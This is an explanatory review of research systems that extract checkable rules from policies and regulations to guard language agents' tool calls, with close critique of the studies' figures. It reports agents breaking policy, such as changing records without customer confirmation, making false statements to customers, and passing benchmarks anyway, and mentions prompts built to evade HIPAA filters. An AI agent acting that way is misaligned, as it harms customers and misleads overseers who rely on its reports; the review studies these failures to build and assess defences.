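# Systems that extract enforceable rules for language agents from regulations and platform policies

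## From policy document to enforced rule

The rules that organisations follow are written in prose, in documents such as an airline's service policy, a company's staff handbook, or the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which US hospitals must follow when handling health records. Since about 2024, researchers have built systems in which a language model reads such a document and turns it into rules that a computer can check. Software can then block an AI agent's action if it would break the policy.

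In this field, an agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a booking system or a web browser. It uses a tool by issuing a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. To change a booking, for instance, it might call `update_reservation_flights` with a reservation number and the new flights. A guard is a separate component between the agent and its tools that checks each proposed call against the rules and allows or blocks it.

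In the simpler arrangement, which has no guard, the developer pastes the policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts, and relies on the model's reasoning for compliance. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents this way on customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline, with a second model playing the customer. The policy goes into the prompt word for word, as *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and it had about a one in four chance of solving the same shop task eight times in a row.

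Those figures are only indirect evidence, because not every failed task is a breach of policy. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured breaches directly. They ran a 26-billion-parameter open model on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, with the policy in the prompt and no guard. They then compared every call that changed a booking or other record with 16 hand-written reference rules. Of 353 such calls, 234 (66.3%) broke at least one rule. That share drops to 36.8% if a customer's single "yes" counts for a whole batch of announced changes.

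Task scores can miss such breaches. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and checks the agent's replies for required information. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could therefore process a return without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to judge transcripts from GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and found violations in 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. These violations include false statements to the customer and ignored preferences, so a guard on tool calls could have prevented only some of them. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, which may well have lower violation rates.

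The tools catch some errors. In τ-bench, they return an error message if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out the free baggage allowance itself. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points to two warnings in the airline policy that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted 18 validation checks in the airline tools and 32 in the shop tools, although the airline policy is more complicated.

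Somebody therefore has to write rules for a guard, and writing them by hand is slow. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) puts the time at five to eight minutes per rule for an experienced annotator.

Attempts to automate the work began in access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which file or record. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) report in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* that the early tools Text2Policy and ACRE used handwritten grammatical patterns to identify the user, action and resource in each rule. Narouei and Takabi later used neural models and semantic role labelling, which marks who does what to whom in a sentence. RAGent and similar systems then used language models that first look up the organisation's own documents. Access rules are simple, such as "nurses may read prescriptions", but agent policies are often messier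 because a clause may depend on what the customer agreed to two turns earlier. GuardAgent, an early guard for agents from 2024, uses a second language model to write and run checking code for each request. Chen, Kang and Li (2025) objected in *SHIELDAGENT* that GuardAgent still relied on the model's own knowledge instead of an external policy, and built a system that extracts its rules from documents.

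### The steps most systems share

The newer systems follow broadly similar steps under different names. Most split the document, find the clauses that bind someone, write each clause as a rule, clean up the set of rules, attach them to actions, and enforce them. Some merge two of these steps or leave one to the user.

The size of the pieces a document is split into affects the rules extracted from it. Datla and colleagues tried single sentences, overlapping windows and whole paragraphs, and paragraphs worked best. Single sentences lost qualifiers found in neighboring sentences, and overlapping windows led the model to restate the same rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy use smaller pieces and replace pronouns to restore lost context, so a sentence about what nurses may and may not do with prescriptions becomes two statements that each name the nurses.

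Much of any policy document is definition or background. A filter can look for the binding clauses by searching for words of obligation and prohibition, exceptions, deadlines and named actors. This reduces the number of calls to the language model, but it may miss an obligation that has none of these cues or is spread across several bullet points.

The language model then turns each clause into a rule, usually by filling in a fixed template. A loose template allows errors. In an early version of Yu and colleagues' compiler, some rules came out inverted and blocked the case that the policy permits. In the later version, the model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a predicate from a prepared list. A predicate is a named condition that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the user has confirmed". Inverted rules disappeared, but a person has to write the list, which contains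 34 predicates for three service domains, and the model cannot write a rule for a clause that needs a condition not on the list.

Systems clean up the extracted rules in different ways. Datla and colleagues have a second model flag faulty rules for correction and then merge near-duplicates. Chen and colleagues alternate between breaking vague rules into concrete ones and merging redundant ones. Yu and colleagues repeat the extraction five times and keep what most runs agree on.

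Even a well-formed rule has no effect until someone binds it to an action by specifying which tool the guard should apply it to. ShieldAgent, the system of Chen and colleagues, groups rules by action, so a request to delete data does not trigger the rules about purchases. The main pipeline of Datla and colleagues stops before binding and produces records that engineers can convert for the enforcement software they use. During enforcement, the guard evaluates the relevant predicates for each proposed call and returns a verdict.

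### One clause that becomes a rule, and one that does not

The airline policy in τ²-bench contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The compiler of Yu and colleagues turns it into a record with five fields:

```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       FORBIDDEN
tools:      update_reservation_flights
predicate:  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"
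```

Before accepting the record, the compiler checks that the predicate is on the list, that the tool exists, and that the tool takes a reservation number, which the predicate needs to look up the cabin.

Suppose a passenger with a basic-economy ticket asks to fly a day later. The agent proposes a call to `update_reservation_flights`. The guard finds the reservation's cabin in the results of earlier tool calls and evaluates the predicate as true, so it blocks the call and returns an error with the rule's name and the original sentence. The agent can then try something else. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the agent declines the change and offers to cancel and rebook.

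The guard takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent's assertion that the ticket is flexible has no effect. Missing facts are harder to handle, because a prohibition allows the call unless a fact makes its predicate true. A precondition blocks the call until its predicate is true, so the compiler favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

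Even this short sentence does not translate exactly into a rule. The policy lets a basic-economy passenger change cabin while keeping the same flights, and the airline's agent makes that change with the same tool. The rule's predicate matches the sentence well enough, but its binding is too wide, so it falsely refuses some upgrades that the policy allows.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a very different sort of clause. Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data, such as health data or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. One condition was that their records explain why these data were necessary and why other data would not suffice. Datla and colleagues extracted this duty as a rule, which is a reasonable rendering of the text. But the duty requires a company to keep a record and mentions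 no agent action, so the "tools" field would stay empty. An auditor could check compliance by reading the records, but a guard could do so only if an engineer invented a link that has no basis in the clause, such as blocking any job that reads special-category data unless it comes with a record number.

An EU amending regulation has also deleted Article 10(5) and moved the duty to the new Article 4a(1)(f). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Rules extracted from the older text now cite a paragraph that no longer exists.

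### Forms of rule, and guards with or without a model

Rules can also take forms other than a five-field record. Yu and colleagues' survey also describes systems that write ordinary program code. Zwerdling and colleagues' system generates a checking function for each tool, while VeriGuard generates policy code and proves that it meets a formal contract. The survey also includes FORGE, which uses Datalog, a logic programming language. The table shows roughly how the basic-economy clause could look in each form.

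| Form of rule | The basic-economy clause in that form | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Structured record | Fields for type, tool, predicate and source sentence | Datla and colleagues, with different fields; Yu and colleagues |
| Logical formula | Always: if `cabin_is_basic_economy`, then not `update_reservation_flights` | Chen and colleagues; FORGE |
| Weighted rule | The same formula, plus a number for how heavily a breach counts | Chen and colleagues |
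| Policy-language code | `allow if input.cabin != "basic_economy"`, with refusal as the default | Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, in the language Rego |
| Program code | `if cabin == "basic_economy": raise PolicyError` | Zwerdling and colleagues; VeriGuard |

Records with a closed vocabulary are easy to check mechanically, because every name in them can be looked up in a list. Program code can express far more, but it also allows more mistakes, so it needs tests or proofs. Chen and colleagues add weights to the rules because some extracted rules will be wrong, and a guard that treated them all as absolute would block too much.

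The form of the rules does not determine how the guard evaluates them. In ShieldAgent, a language model plans the checks and works out which predicates are true. Yu and colleagues' PolicyGuard compiles the policy into checklists, and a language model reads the whole dialogue at every call that would change a record. GuardAgent's model writes new code for each request. VeriGuard verifies its code in advance but still needs a model at run time to match the agent's data to the code's inputs.

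The guard from Yu and colleagues and the functions from Zwerdling and colleagues don't call a model while the agent is running. Neither do Rego rules, which a conventional policy engine evaluates. All three give the same answer for the same facts, and the guard from Yu and colleagues does so within microseconds, but they also enforce a defective rule exactly as written. A language model can at least attempt to check conditions that have no simple test, such as whether the agent listed the details of a change before the customer agreed to it, but each check requires a model call and may be wrong.

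### Measures of error, and what they measure

Suppose an agent proposes 100 tool calls, 20 of which break the policy. The guard blocks 24 calls: 18 of the 20 violations and 6 of the 80 permitted calls.

- Precision is the share of blocked calls that were violations: 18/24 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the guard blocked: 18/20 = 90%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82. It is low whenever either of them is low.
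- The false positive rate is the share of permitted calls that the guard blocked: 6/80 = 7.5%. Each of these is a false refusal.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are in the test. If only 1 call in 100 broke the policy, a guard with the same recall and false positive rate would block about 83 calls in every 1,000. Only 9 of those would be violations, a precision of 11%. A benchmark with many violations can make a guard look much more precise than it would be at a service desk where violations are rare.

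Researchers use the same measures for extraction, with passages of the policy document in place of tool calls. Datla and colleagues count a hit when an extracted rule points to a passage that human annotators also marked as containing a rule. They match passages by identifier or citation, so a high F1 means that the system found the right passages, but the content of the rules needs a separate score. Chen and colleagues report a different kind of recall, the share of violated rules that the guard names as violated.

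These numbers bear on three different questions: whether each rule is faithful to its clause, whether every binding clause has a rule, and whether the rules can work once a guard enforces them. A system can do well on one of these while failing another.

A rule can be faithful to a clause only if the clause has a settled meaning, and some clauses do not. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* found that the airline policy leaves room for sequences such as an upgrade followed by a modification. After a passenger upgrades out of basic economy, `cabin_is_basic_economy` is false and the rule no longer prevents a change to new flights. It is unclear whether the policy's drafters meant to allow this, and two careful annotators could disagree about the correct rule.

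Coverage can be high even when the rules are poor. Datla and colleagues count a passage as covered once one extracted rule points to it, even if that rule omits an exception or another duty in the passage. Conversely, a short rule set may be accurate throughout but include no rules for half the document.

A rule can also follow its clause literally and still be useless. The shop policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. Yu and colleagues' compiler first turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed to authenticate them. No conversation could have got past authentication under that rule.

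## Extracted rules compared with human annotation

The most direct way to check whether an extracted rule is faithful to its clause is to have people write rules from the same text and compare the two. Datla and colleagues did this for their pipeline, Policy→Tests, on four documents: Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk AI systems; parts of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST; the HIPAA Privacy Rule; and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal company policy. They also publish many of the intermediate counts, so readers can check the headline results, but some of the counts don't add up.

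### How Policy→Tests builds a rule

The pipeline first splits a document into paragraphs and gives each one an identifier, which every rule from that paragraph carries. An optional filter picks out binding clauses. It also labels each clause as an obligation, prohibition, exception, exemption or definition, and records any deadline, threshold or cross-reference.

A language model then reads each remaining passage, along with a few worked examples, and fills in a fixed record. For the record-keeping duty in Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, the record might look like this (the values are illustrative):

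```
source:            EU AI Act, Article 10(5)(f), passage identifier
actor:             provider
data_domain:       special-category personal data
context:           bias detection in a high-risk system
hazard:            unnecessary use of sensitive data
requirement:       record why these data were needed and
                   why other data would not do
conditions:        provider uses such data to detect bias
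exceptions:        none
severity:          high
is_testable:       yes
evidence_signals:  log_check, attest_check
```

The actor, data domain and context come from fixed lists, while the hazard, requirement, conditions and exceptions are free text. The evidence signals come from a list of eight, including logs, configuration files, access records and the system's own inputs and outputs. The schema in the paper's appendix has no fields for conditions or exceptions and rejects unlisted fields, so it is probably a shortened version of the one that produced the results.

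A second model call checks the record for a missing hazard, an empty scope, unverifiable evidence, and a requirement that conflicts with its own exceptions. If it finds a fault, another call makes the smallest edit that fixes it. Datla and colleagues infer the reviewer's value from the change in scores when they switch it on. They did not compare its verdicts with human judgments.

Three further checks are optional. One rejects records without usable evidence fields. Another rewords the source clause slightly to see whether the extracted rule changes, for example from an obligation to a prohibition. The third looks for contradictions by translating the rules into logical constraints and passing them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. If two rules cover overlapping situations and one requires what the other forbids, no values satisfy both,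 and the solver reports a conflict. This check can't catch a rule that misreads its clause but doesn't conflict with any other rule. The published ablation, which switches parts of the pipeline on and off, doesn't cover any of the three checks, so their contribution is unclear.

The pipeline then removes duplicates, first merging records whose fields are identical and then those that are very similar in meaning. For example, it merged two rules from Article 10(5) into a single obligation. One required providers to verify and document that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect bias. The other was the record-keeping duty shown above. This merger is debatable, because a provider could write down reasons without having verified them.

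Finally, a model can determine whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail check and what evidence would settle it. For testable rules about the system's inputs and outputs, it also writes sample prompts, some harmless and some intended to provoke a violation. Processing the four documents cost about $20 in total and took half an hour to three hours per document. Experienced annotators would need roughly 32 to 51 hours to write the same 385 rules, at five to eight minutes per rule.

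### The human gold set

Two annotators independently read each passage, decided whether it contained any rules, wrote out each rule field by field and judged whether it was testable. A senior reviewer settled disagreements. The annotators first practised on 30 items. In 5% of their later assignments, Datla and colleagues used passages with known answers to check whether the annotators' standards had drifted.

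They measured agreement mainly with Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of passages and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The annotators' κ was 0.83 for whether a passage contains a rule, 0.76 for whether a rule is testable and 0.64 for the hazard. For the actors, where annotators could choose several labels, Datla and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's α, and got 0.63. Trained people mostly agree on where the rules are, but disagree fairly often about whom a rule binds. No system can score very reliably on a field where human answers vary this much.

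Datla and colleagues report 427 gold rules in five sets of 51, 117, 42, 77 and 140, and four of these counts exactly match the numbers of unique rules that the pipeline produced for the four documents. Annotators writing rules from scratch would be unlikely to match all four counts. The 427 may be the pipeline's own rules, mislabelled as gold rules, or the annotators may have started from the pipeline's output and corrected it. If the annotators corrected the pipeline's output, the gold set is not independent and probably favours the pipeline, although the low similarity scores reported below make outright copying unlikely.

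The set of 42 rules belongs to none of the four documents. It probably comes from a fifth document that Datla and colleagues apparently removed from the corpus table without updating the totals. The rows add up to 225 candidate passages, 475 extracted rules and 385 unique rules, but the printed totals are 276, 522 and 427.

### Results by document

| Document | Gold passages | Coverage | Passage F1 | Field similarity | Testable rules | Testable from inputs and outputs |
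|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 17 of 51 (33.3%) | 0 |
| NIST framework | 33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 66 of 77 (85.7%) | 31 |
| Microsoft standard | 71 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 105 of 140 (75.0%) | 7 |

The pipeline found a rule in about three quarters of the gold passages for three of the documents, but in only 11 of 20 (55%) for the EU AI Act. With so few passages, the 95% confidence interval for the EU figure runs from 35% to 75%, so the gap between documents may be partly due to chance.

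The F1 score of 0.79 that the paper reports for the EU AI Act cannot be right as printed. Coverage here equals passage recall, since both count the gold passages that some rule points to. With a recall of 0.55, F1 cannot exceed 2 × 1 × 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.71, even if the pipeline never picks a wrong passage.

A further column, which I have left out of the table above, would be worth more if it were not a copy. 

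The column for the accuracy of the pipeline's "testable" labels matches the coverage column exactly, including the margins of error. That could happen if the pipeline correctly labelled every passage it found and each missed passage counted as an error. But the annotators only reached a κ of 0.76 with each other on this label, so a perfect record is hard to believe, and the column probably provides no evidence about testability.

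Field similarity is the only column that measures the rules' content. The actor, data domain and context fields each score 1 if they share at least one item with the gold rule and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the similarity of the free-text fields from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues average the scores over fields and then over passages, and get between 0.24 and 0.30.

Datla and colleagues write in their abstract that the rules "closely match strong human baselines" on both passages and rule content. This is a fair description of the passage results for three of the four documents, but it is hard to reconcile with a content score below a third. Missed passages may account for part of the low score, if these count as zero, but dividing each score by coverage to remove that effect only raises the range to 0.34–0.44. Free-text fields can be worded in many ways, so two careful annotators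 might also get a low score from the same rater. Because they report no human-to-human score on this scale, the claim about content is unsupported rather than refuted.

The share of testable rules varies with the subject of the document. HIPAA regulates particular uses and disclosures of health records, and 31 of its rules concern things visible in a system's inputs and outputs. Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act mostly regulate how a company manages risk, data and documentation, and none of their rules concern anything visible there. Across the four documents, only 45 of 385 rules (12%) can be tested from inputs and outputs. A guard on tool calls might also be able to use access records or logs, so it could check more than 12% of the rules, but most rules about management processes don't describe an action it could block.

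### Repairs, merges and lost qualifiers

Datla and colleagues tested the review and de-duplication steps with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The coverage values match fractions of 71 passages, so the test apparently used only the Microsoft document.

With GPT-5-mini, review and repair raised coverage from 0.930 to 0.944 and field similarity from 0.364 to 0.389. With GPT-4o-mini, field similarity also rose, from 0.253 to 0.294, but coverage fell from 0.888 to 0.803 and the similarity of the requirement field fell from 0.395 to 0.269. The repair step seems to have discarded or damaged some usable rules with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model. The paper's text nevertheless reports that coverage improved with both models.

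With GPT-5-mini, de-duplication reduced coverage from 0.944 to 0.887, so four passages lost their only rule. Coverage should not have dropped, because a merged rule is supposed to keep pointers to all its source passages. Either the pointers were lost or the matching did not use them.

The overall similarity score also hides large differences between fields. With GPT-5-mini and repair, exceptions scored 0.93, actors 0.66, requirements 0.56 and conditions 0.43. Exceptions may score high because most clauses have none and two empty fields count as agreement. The overall average was 0.39, which is possible only if the fields missing from the table (hazard, data domain and context) scored close to zero. Mismatched labels could cause those low scores without serious misreading, so the average may understate performance on the fields that matter most for enforcement. GPT-5-mini also scored higher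 than GPT-4o-mini throughout the similarity column, and a stronger model might well score higher still.

Datla and colleagues list the errors that kept coming back, though without counts:

- The model softens or drops qualifiers.
- It assigns a rule to the wrong actor or situation when the relevant words are in another section or behind a cross-reference.
- It mishandles nested exceptions, double negatives and clauses that bind several parties.
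- It misses conditions that the passage only implies, and struggles with unclear timing.
- It forces fine distinctions into coarse fields, which blurs "may", "should" and "shall".

Most of these errors would change what a guard does. If a policy allows a refund "within 24 hours of booking" and the extracted rule omits the time limit, the guard allows refunds it should block. If the rule omits an exception to a prohibition, the guard refuses requests that the policy permits.

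### The HIPAA trial

Datla and colleagues also wrote three of the HIPAA rules as output filters in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for screening a model's replies. The rules allow health information to be handled only for permitted purposes, prohibit the use of genetic information for insurance underwriting, and require disclosure of any payment behind a marketing message. The researchers compared otherwise identical assistants with and without the filters, using a language model to judge each reply against the rule records.

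| Prompts | Violation rate without filters | Violation rate with filters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 plain | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 20 obfuscated | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 20 compositional | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| All 60 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The large drop comes almost entirely from prompts designed to get around the policy. But the trial is weak evidence of extraction accuracy, because the filters and the judge used the same extracted rules. If a rule misstated HIPAA, the filter would enforce the error and the judge would count the result as compliant. The trial also gives no count of false refusals, even though a filter could reach a violation rate of zero by blocking every reply.

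The paper does not fully explain its rates. With twenty prompts and one pass-or-fail verdict per prompt, every rate would be a multiple of 0.05, so figures such as 0.58 and 0.08 must average several runs or verdicts. The three rules were also hand-picked from 77, and they are among the easiest to enforce because the evidence for each appears in the system's inputs and outputs.

### Scoring the type of rule

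Another study, *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026), quantifies the confusion between "may" and "shall". It extracted rules from 81 pages of policies at the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand. Mistral 7B, a small open model, labeled each rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, and its label matched the human label for 86.9% of 443 rules.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "obligation" would score 69.5% (308 of the rules are obligations). Of the 75 permissions, the model recognised 49 and labelled 22 as obligations. A guard that made this error could require a step that the policy leaves optional. A simple statistical classifier trained on the university's own labels did better overall, at 90.3%.

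Performance also depended heavily on wording. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the average F1 across the types fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and F1 for permissions was 0.04. Leases often grant permissions with the words "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model classified these clauses as obligations because of the word "shall". The statistical classifier did no better on leases, even after training on them. A good score on one organisation's handbook is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will perform on another's contracts.

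A correctly labelled sentence must still be turned into a rule. Kaewsawee and colleagues next had the model write each rule as a logical formula, which worked for 351 of 443. Many of the other 92 were long or compound sentences. One of them lets students join a waiting list and also specifies how staff must serve them. The pipeline translated such sentences directly into its final format, SHACL, a language for checking data against constraints.

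Kaewsawee and colleagues then tested the results for 69 rules on sample records that should pass or fail, and got an F1 of 0.866. This test comes closer than a type label to measuring what a rule does. However, the score may not hold for the remaining rules, because the 69 are fewer than a sixth of the total and the same project produced the reference rules, the vocabulary and the system's output.

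### Scoring with tests the system wrote itself

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy did not compare their Rego rules with human ones. Their system rejected 96 of 485 access-control statements from an earlier dataset as too ambiguous and wrote rules for the other 389, of which 371 compiled. They report this as a compile rate of 95.3%, but it is 76.5% of all the statements.

For each compiled policy, the system then generated a request that the policy should allow and one that it should refuse. The policies allowed 82.2% of the requests they should have allowed and refused 98.9% of those they should have refused. The second figure is very weak evidence that the rules are correct, because the policies refuse by default and a rule that never allowed anything would pass every refusal test.

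The bigger problem is that the system derives the tests from the same extracted subject, action, resource and condition that it uses to write the rule. If it extracts "nurses" where the policy has "doctors", the rule gives nurses access, the test checks that they get it, and the incorrect rule passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this risk and plan to separate test generation from rule writing.

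The score also depends on the test generator. The pass rate for allowed requests was 82.2% with tests written by a language model and 62.1% with tests written by a fixed program. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures to the tests rather than the policies. They may be right, since their test generators struggle with nested conditions and times of day, but faulty tests would also mean that a pass is not strong evidence of a correct policy.

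### Scoring on dangerous and harmless scenarios

A set of scenarios from outside the system avoids this circularity. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a small language for guard rules that each specify a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. They wrote most of their rules by hand, but used OpenAI's o1 to generate the rules in one experiment.

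For embodied agents, which carry out physical tasks such as pouring water or heating food, the rules generated by o1 had a reported precision of 95.56% and recall of 70.96%. The source text was ten safety guidelines summarised by hand from SafeAgentBench, a collection of dangerous household tasks, rather than a policy document. The model also received 25 of the collection's 250 tasks as examples, and the evaluation counted how many of the other 225 the rules stopped. The rules must have stopped 215, since 215/225 is 95.56%, the reported precision.

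The share of dangerous tasks that a guard stops is normally called its recall, so the label "precision" looks wrong. The 70.96% also includes harmless versions of the tasks, such as pouring water on a houseplant instead of a laptop. Wang and colleagues do not give the counts, but 215 correct stops and 88 stops of harmless tasks would produce this figure (215/303), which would then be the precision. If the two labels are swapped, the rules stopped nearly all the dangerous tasks, but about three in ten of the tasks they stopped were harmless.

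Their examples fit that reading. When asked for a rule against unsafe pouring of liquids, o1 wrote one that banned all pouring. The rules also missed some hazards. One did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe, and another did not check whether the robot was holding a lit candle. In a separate test on code, the rules stopped 87.26% of risky programs but tended to protect only the files that had appeared in the examples.

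A small test on traffic law is closer to extraction from a policy document. The rules o1 wrote prevented a violation in five of eight driving scenarios. One failure was an error of scope, because o1 applied a 30 km/h limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

Scenario tests show what a rule does, which a comparison of texts cannot, but they only reveal errors that a scenario triggers. The guidelines came from the same collection as the test tasks, so the 95.56% probably overstates how well o1 would do with guidelines written for another purpose.

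### Exact match or faithfulness

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) evaluates the same extracted rules with two measures and gives the clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters. The study uses 714 sentences from the requirements of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference-management system. A language model fills in a template for each sentence, and a compiler with fixed rules turns the templates into a graph of permissions, prohibitions, automatic responses and groupings, in a format that NIST has standardised.

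They first scored the output in the usual way, by exact match with one annotator's rules, and only 44.5% of the sentences passed. They then checked whether the rules in each output matched the meaning of the original sentence. By this measure, which they call faithfulness, 95.7% passed.

Exact match is much stricter partly because every component has to agree. If two people agreed on the type, actor, action and resource 85% of the time each, and independently, their full rules would match only 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% of the time. Many of the differences are harmless, as when an annotator writes `appointment_detail` and the system writes `appointment_details`. Kaewsawee and colleagues saw a similar effect with 15 rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The model's property names matched the official vocabulary in one case when it generated them freely and in 11 when it was restricted to a list.

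The choice of yardstick can even reverse the order of two systems. Habib and colleagues compared theirs with a simpler method, in which the same model writes rules directly and receives the correct type of rule in advance:

| | Exact match | Faithful | Correct with no problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template system, all 714 sentences | 44.5% | 95.7% | 77.0% |
| Direct extraction, all 714 sentences | 44.7% | 90.3% | 71.3% |
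| Template system, 54 conference sentences | 29.6% | 100% | 64.8% |
| Direct extraction, 54 conference sentences | 74.1% | 79.6% | 50.0% |

On the conference sentences, direct extraction scores far higher on exact match but clearly lower on faithfulness. The examples in its prompt followed the annotator's conventions, and its output did too. Copying these conventions raised its exact-match score even when the rule was wrong according to the later reading.

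The faithfulness measure counts an output as faithful even if it has a minor problem, which can be a resource name that is too general. That can be serious in access control, because a rule that covers a patient's whole record when the sentence mentions only an identification number grants too much access. Elsewhere in the same study, Habib and colleagues deliberately insert this kind of fault and treat it as an error. For rules that a guard will enforce, the 77.0% of outputs with no problem is the safer figure, though it also excludes some outputs with harmless problems.

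The marking was reasonably fair between systems, since the markers saw the outputs in shuffled order and without system names. But the markers were the authors, with help from a language model, and they marked each output only once. A stricter marking guide or an outside marker could raise or lower the 95.7%.

Of the 31 outputs with errors, 18 recorded a permission or duty only as a grouping, for example by placing a list inside the system without letting anyone view it. Seven gave an automatic response the wrong trigger, four dropped a condition, one named the wrong object and one came from an empty sentence. Habib and colleagues built a check that turns each rule back into English and uses a model to judge whether the source sentence supports it. This check and a few fixed tests sent 75 sentences to human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Three of the five missed errors were dropped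 conditions, an error type also on Datla and colleagues' list.

Even a rule that matches the policy can lose its condition when it is exported to enforcement software. NIST's software cannot evaluate conditions, so the ordinary export grants 98 of 715 permissions unconditionally, although the policy limits them. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that omits these permissions and has the application check them instead.

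Evaluation measures can give very different results for the same faulty rule. For example, a policy might state that nurses may read prescriptions during their shift, while the extracted rule allows them to do so at any time.

| Yardstick | Result for the faulty rule |
|---|---|
| Passage match | Correct, because the rule points to the right passage |
| Type of rule | Correct, because it is a permission |
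| Compilation | Passes |
| Tests from the extracted components | Passes, because the tests lack the condition too |
| Outside scenarios | Passes, unless one involves a nurse who is off duty |
| Field similarity | Loses some credit for the missing condition |
| Exact match | Fails, if the annotator recorded the condition |
| Faithfulness to the sentence | Fails |

### When the gold set is wrong

All comparisons with human rules assume that the human rules are right, and an earlier study by the same group gives some reason to doubt this. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models on the same 714 sentences and reported exact matches with the group's own annotation of 97.3% to 99.6%. When the group later checked that system's released output for faithfulness, only 90.2% passed, with errors in 70 sentences.

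These numbers are hard to reconcile unless the annotation contains errors. At most 19 sentences, or 2.7% of the outputs, differed from the annotation. So if both studies scored the same output, at least 51 of the 70 faulty sentences matched the annotation exactly, and the annotation has the same faults under the later marking guide. A system can apparently score almost perfectly by reproducing an annotator's mistakes or habits.

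An independent annotator agreed with the original labels for the type of rule, the easiest part to label, at a κ of 0.84 overall. For automatic responses, κ was as low as 0.21 in one dataset, which had only six of them. After a review, Kaewsawee and colleagues corrected 12 of their own labels from permission to obligation or prohibition, about one in seven of the original permissions.

Labels can also be correct by some standard but not follow from the policy that the system received. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that build AI agents, tests for this. A model lists the rules in the policy, with a quotation for each, and a judge model classifies each gold label as following from the rules, contradicting them or concerning something they leave open. The judge then repeats the classification twice, once without the rules that the label supposedly needs and once, as a control,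 without the same number of random rules. If the label stops following only when the rules it supposedly needs are removed, it depends on the policy.

In the benchmark's compliance task, the policy defines some terms more narrowly than CUAD, the collection of annotated contracts that supplied the labels. An agent that applied the policy exactly as written would therefore lose points on some cases.

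## How ShieldAgent builds probabilistic rules from policy documents

ShieldAgent, the guard built by Chen and colleagues, gives each extracted rule a weight so that a faulty rule does less harm. It learns the weights from examples of safe and unsafe actions, and it adds up the weights of the rules that a proposed action would break.

Chen and colleagues presented ShieldAgent at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They built it mainly for agents that use websites, and their example rules come from GitLab, a platform for hosting software code. They did not compare the extracted rules with human-written ones, so the only evidence on extraction accuracy is the prompts, the procedure and a few published rules.

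### Two extraction steps

GPT-4o first reads the document section by section and records each policy in four fields:

- The term definition explains any words a reader needs in order to understand the policy on its own.
- The scope gives the conditions under which the policy applies, such as a period, region or group of users.
- The description is the restriction or guideline itself.
- The reference is the place in the source document that the policy comes from.

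The prompt tells the model to copy the original wording, keep policies separate and enter "None" if a definition or scope is unclear. At least until the next step, copying should preserve the qualifiers that Datla and colleagues' model tended to drop.

A second call to GPT-4o then turns each policy into one or more rules. Chen and colleagues write a rule as r = [P, T, φ, t], where P is its set of predicates, T a description in ordinary language, φ a logical formula and t the type of rule. Here is one of their GitLab examples, with the policy text shortened:

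```
policy:      no access to, or change, deletion or dissemination
             of, confidential information without authorisation
scope:       GitLab's own data and users' data on its services
reference:   handbook, acceptable use policy
predicates:  is_confidential_data   (condition)
             user_authorized        (condition)
             delete_data            (action)
formula:     (is_confidential_data AND NOT is_authorized_user)
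             IMPLIES NOT delete_data
```

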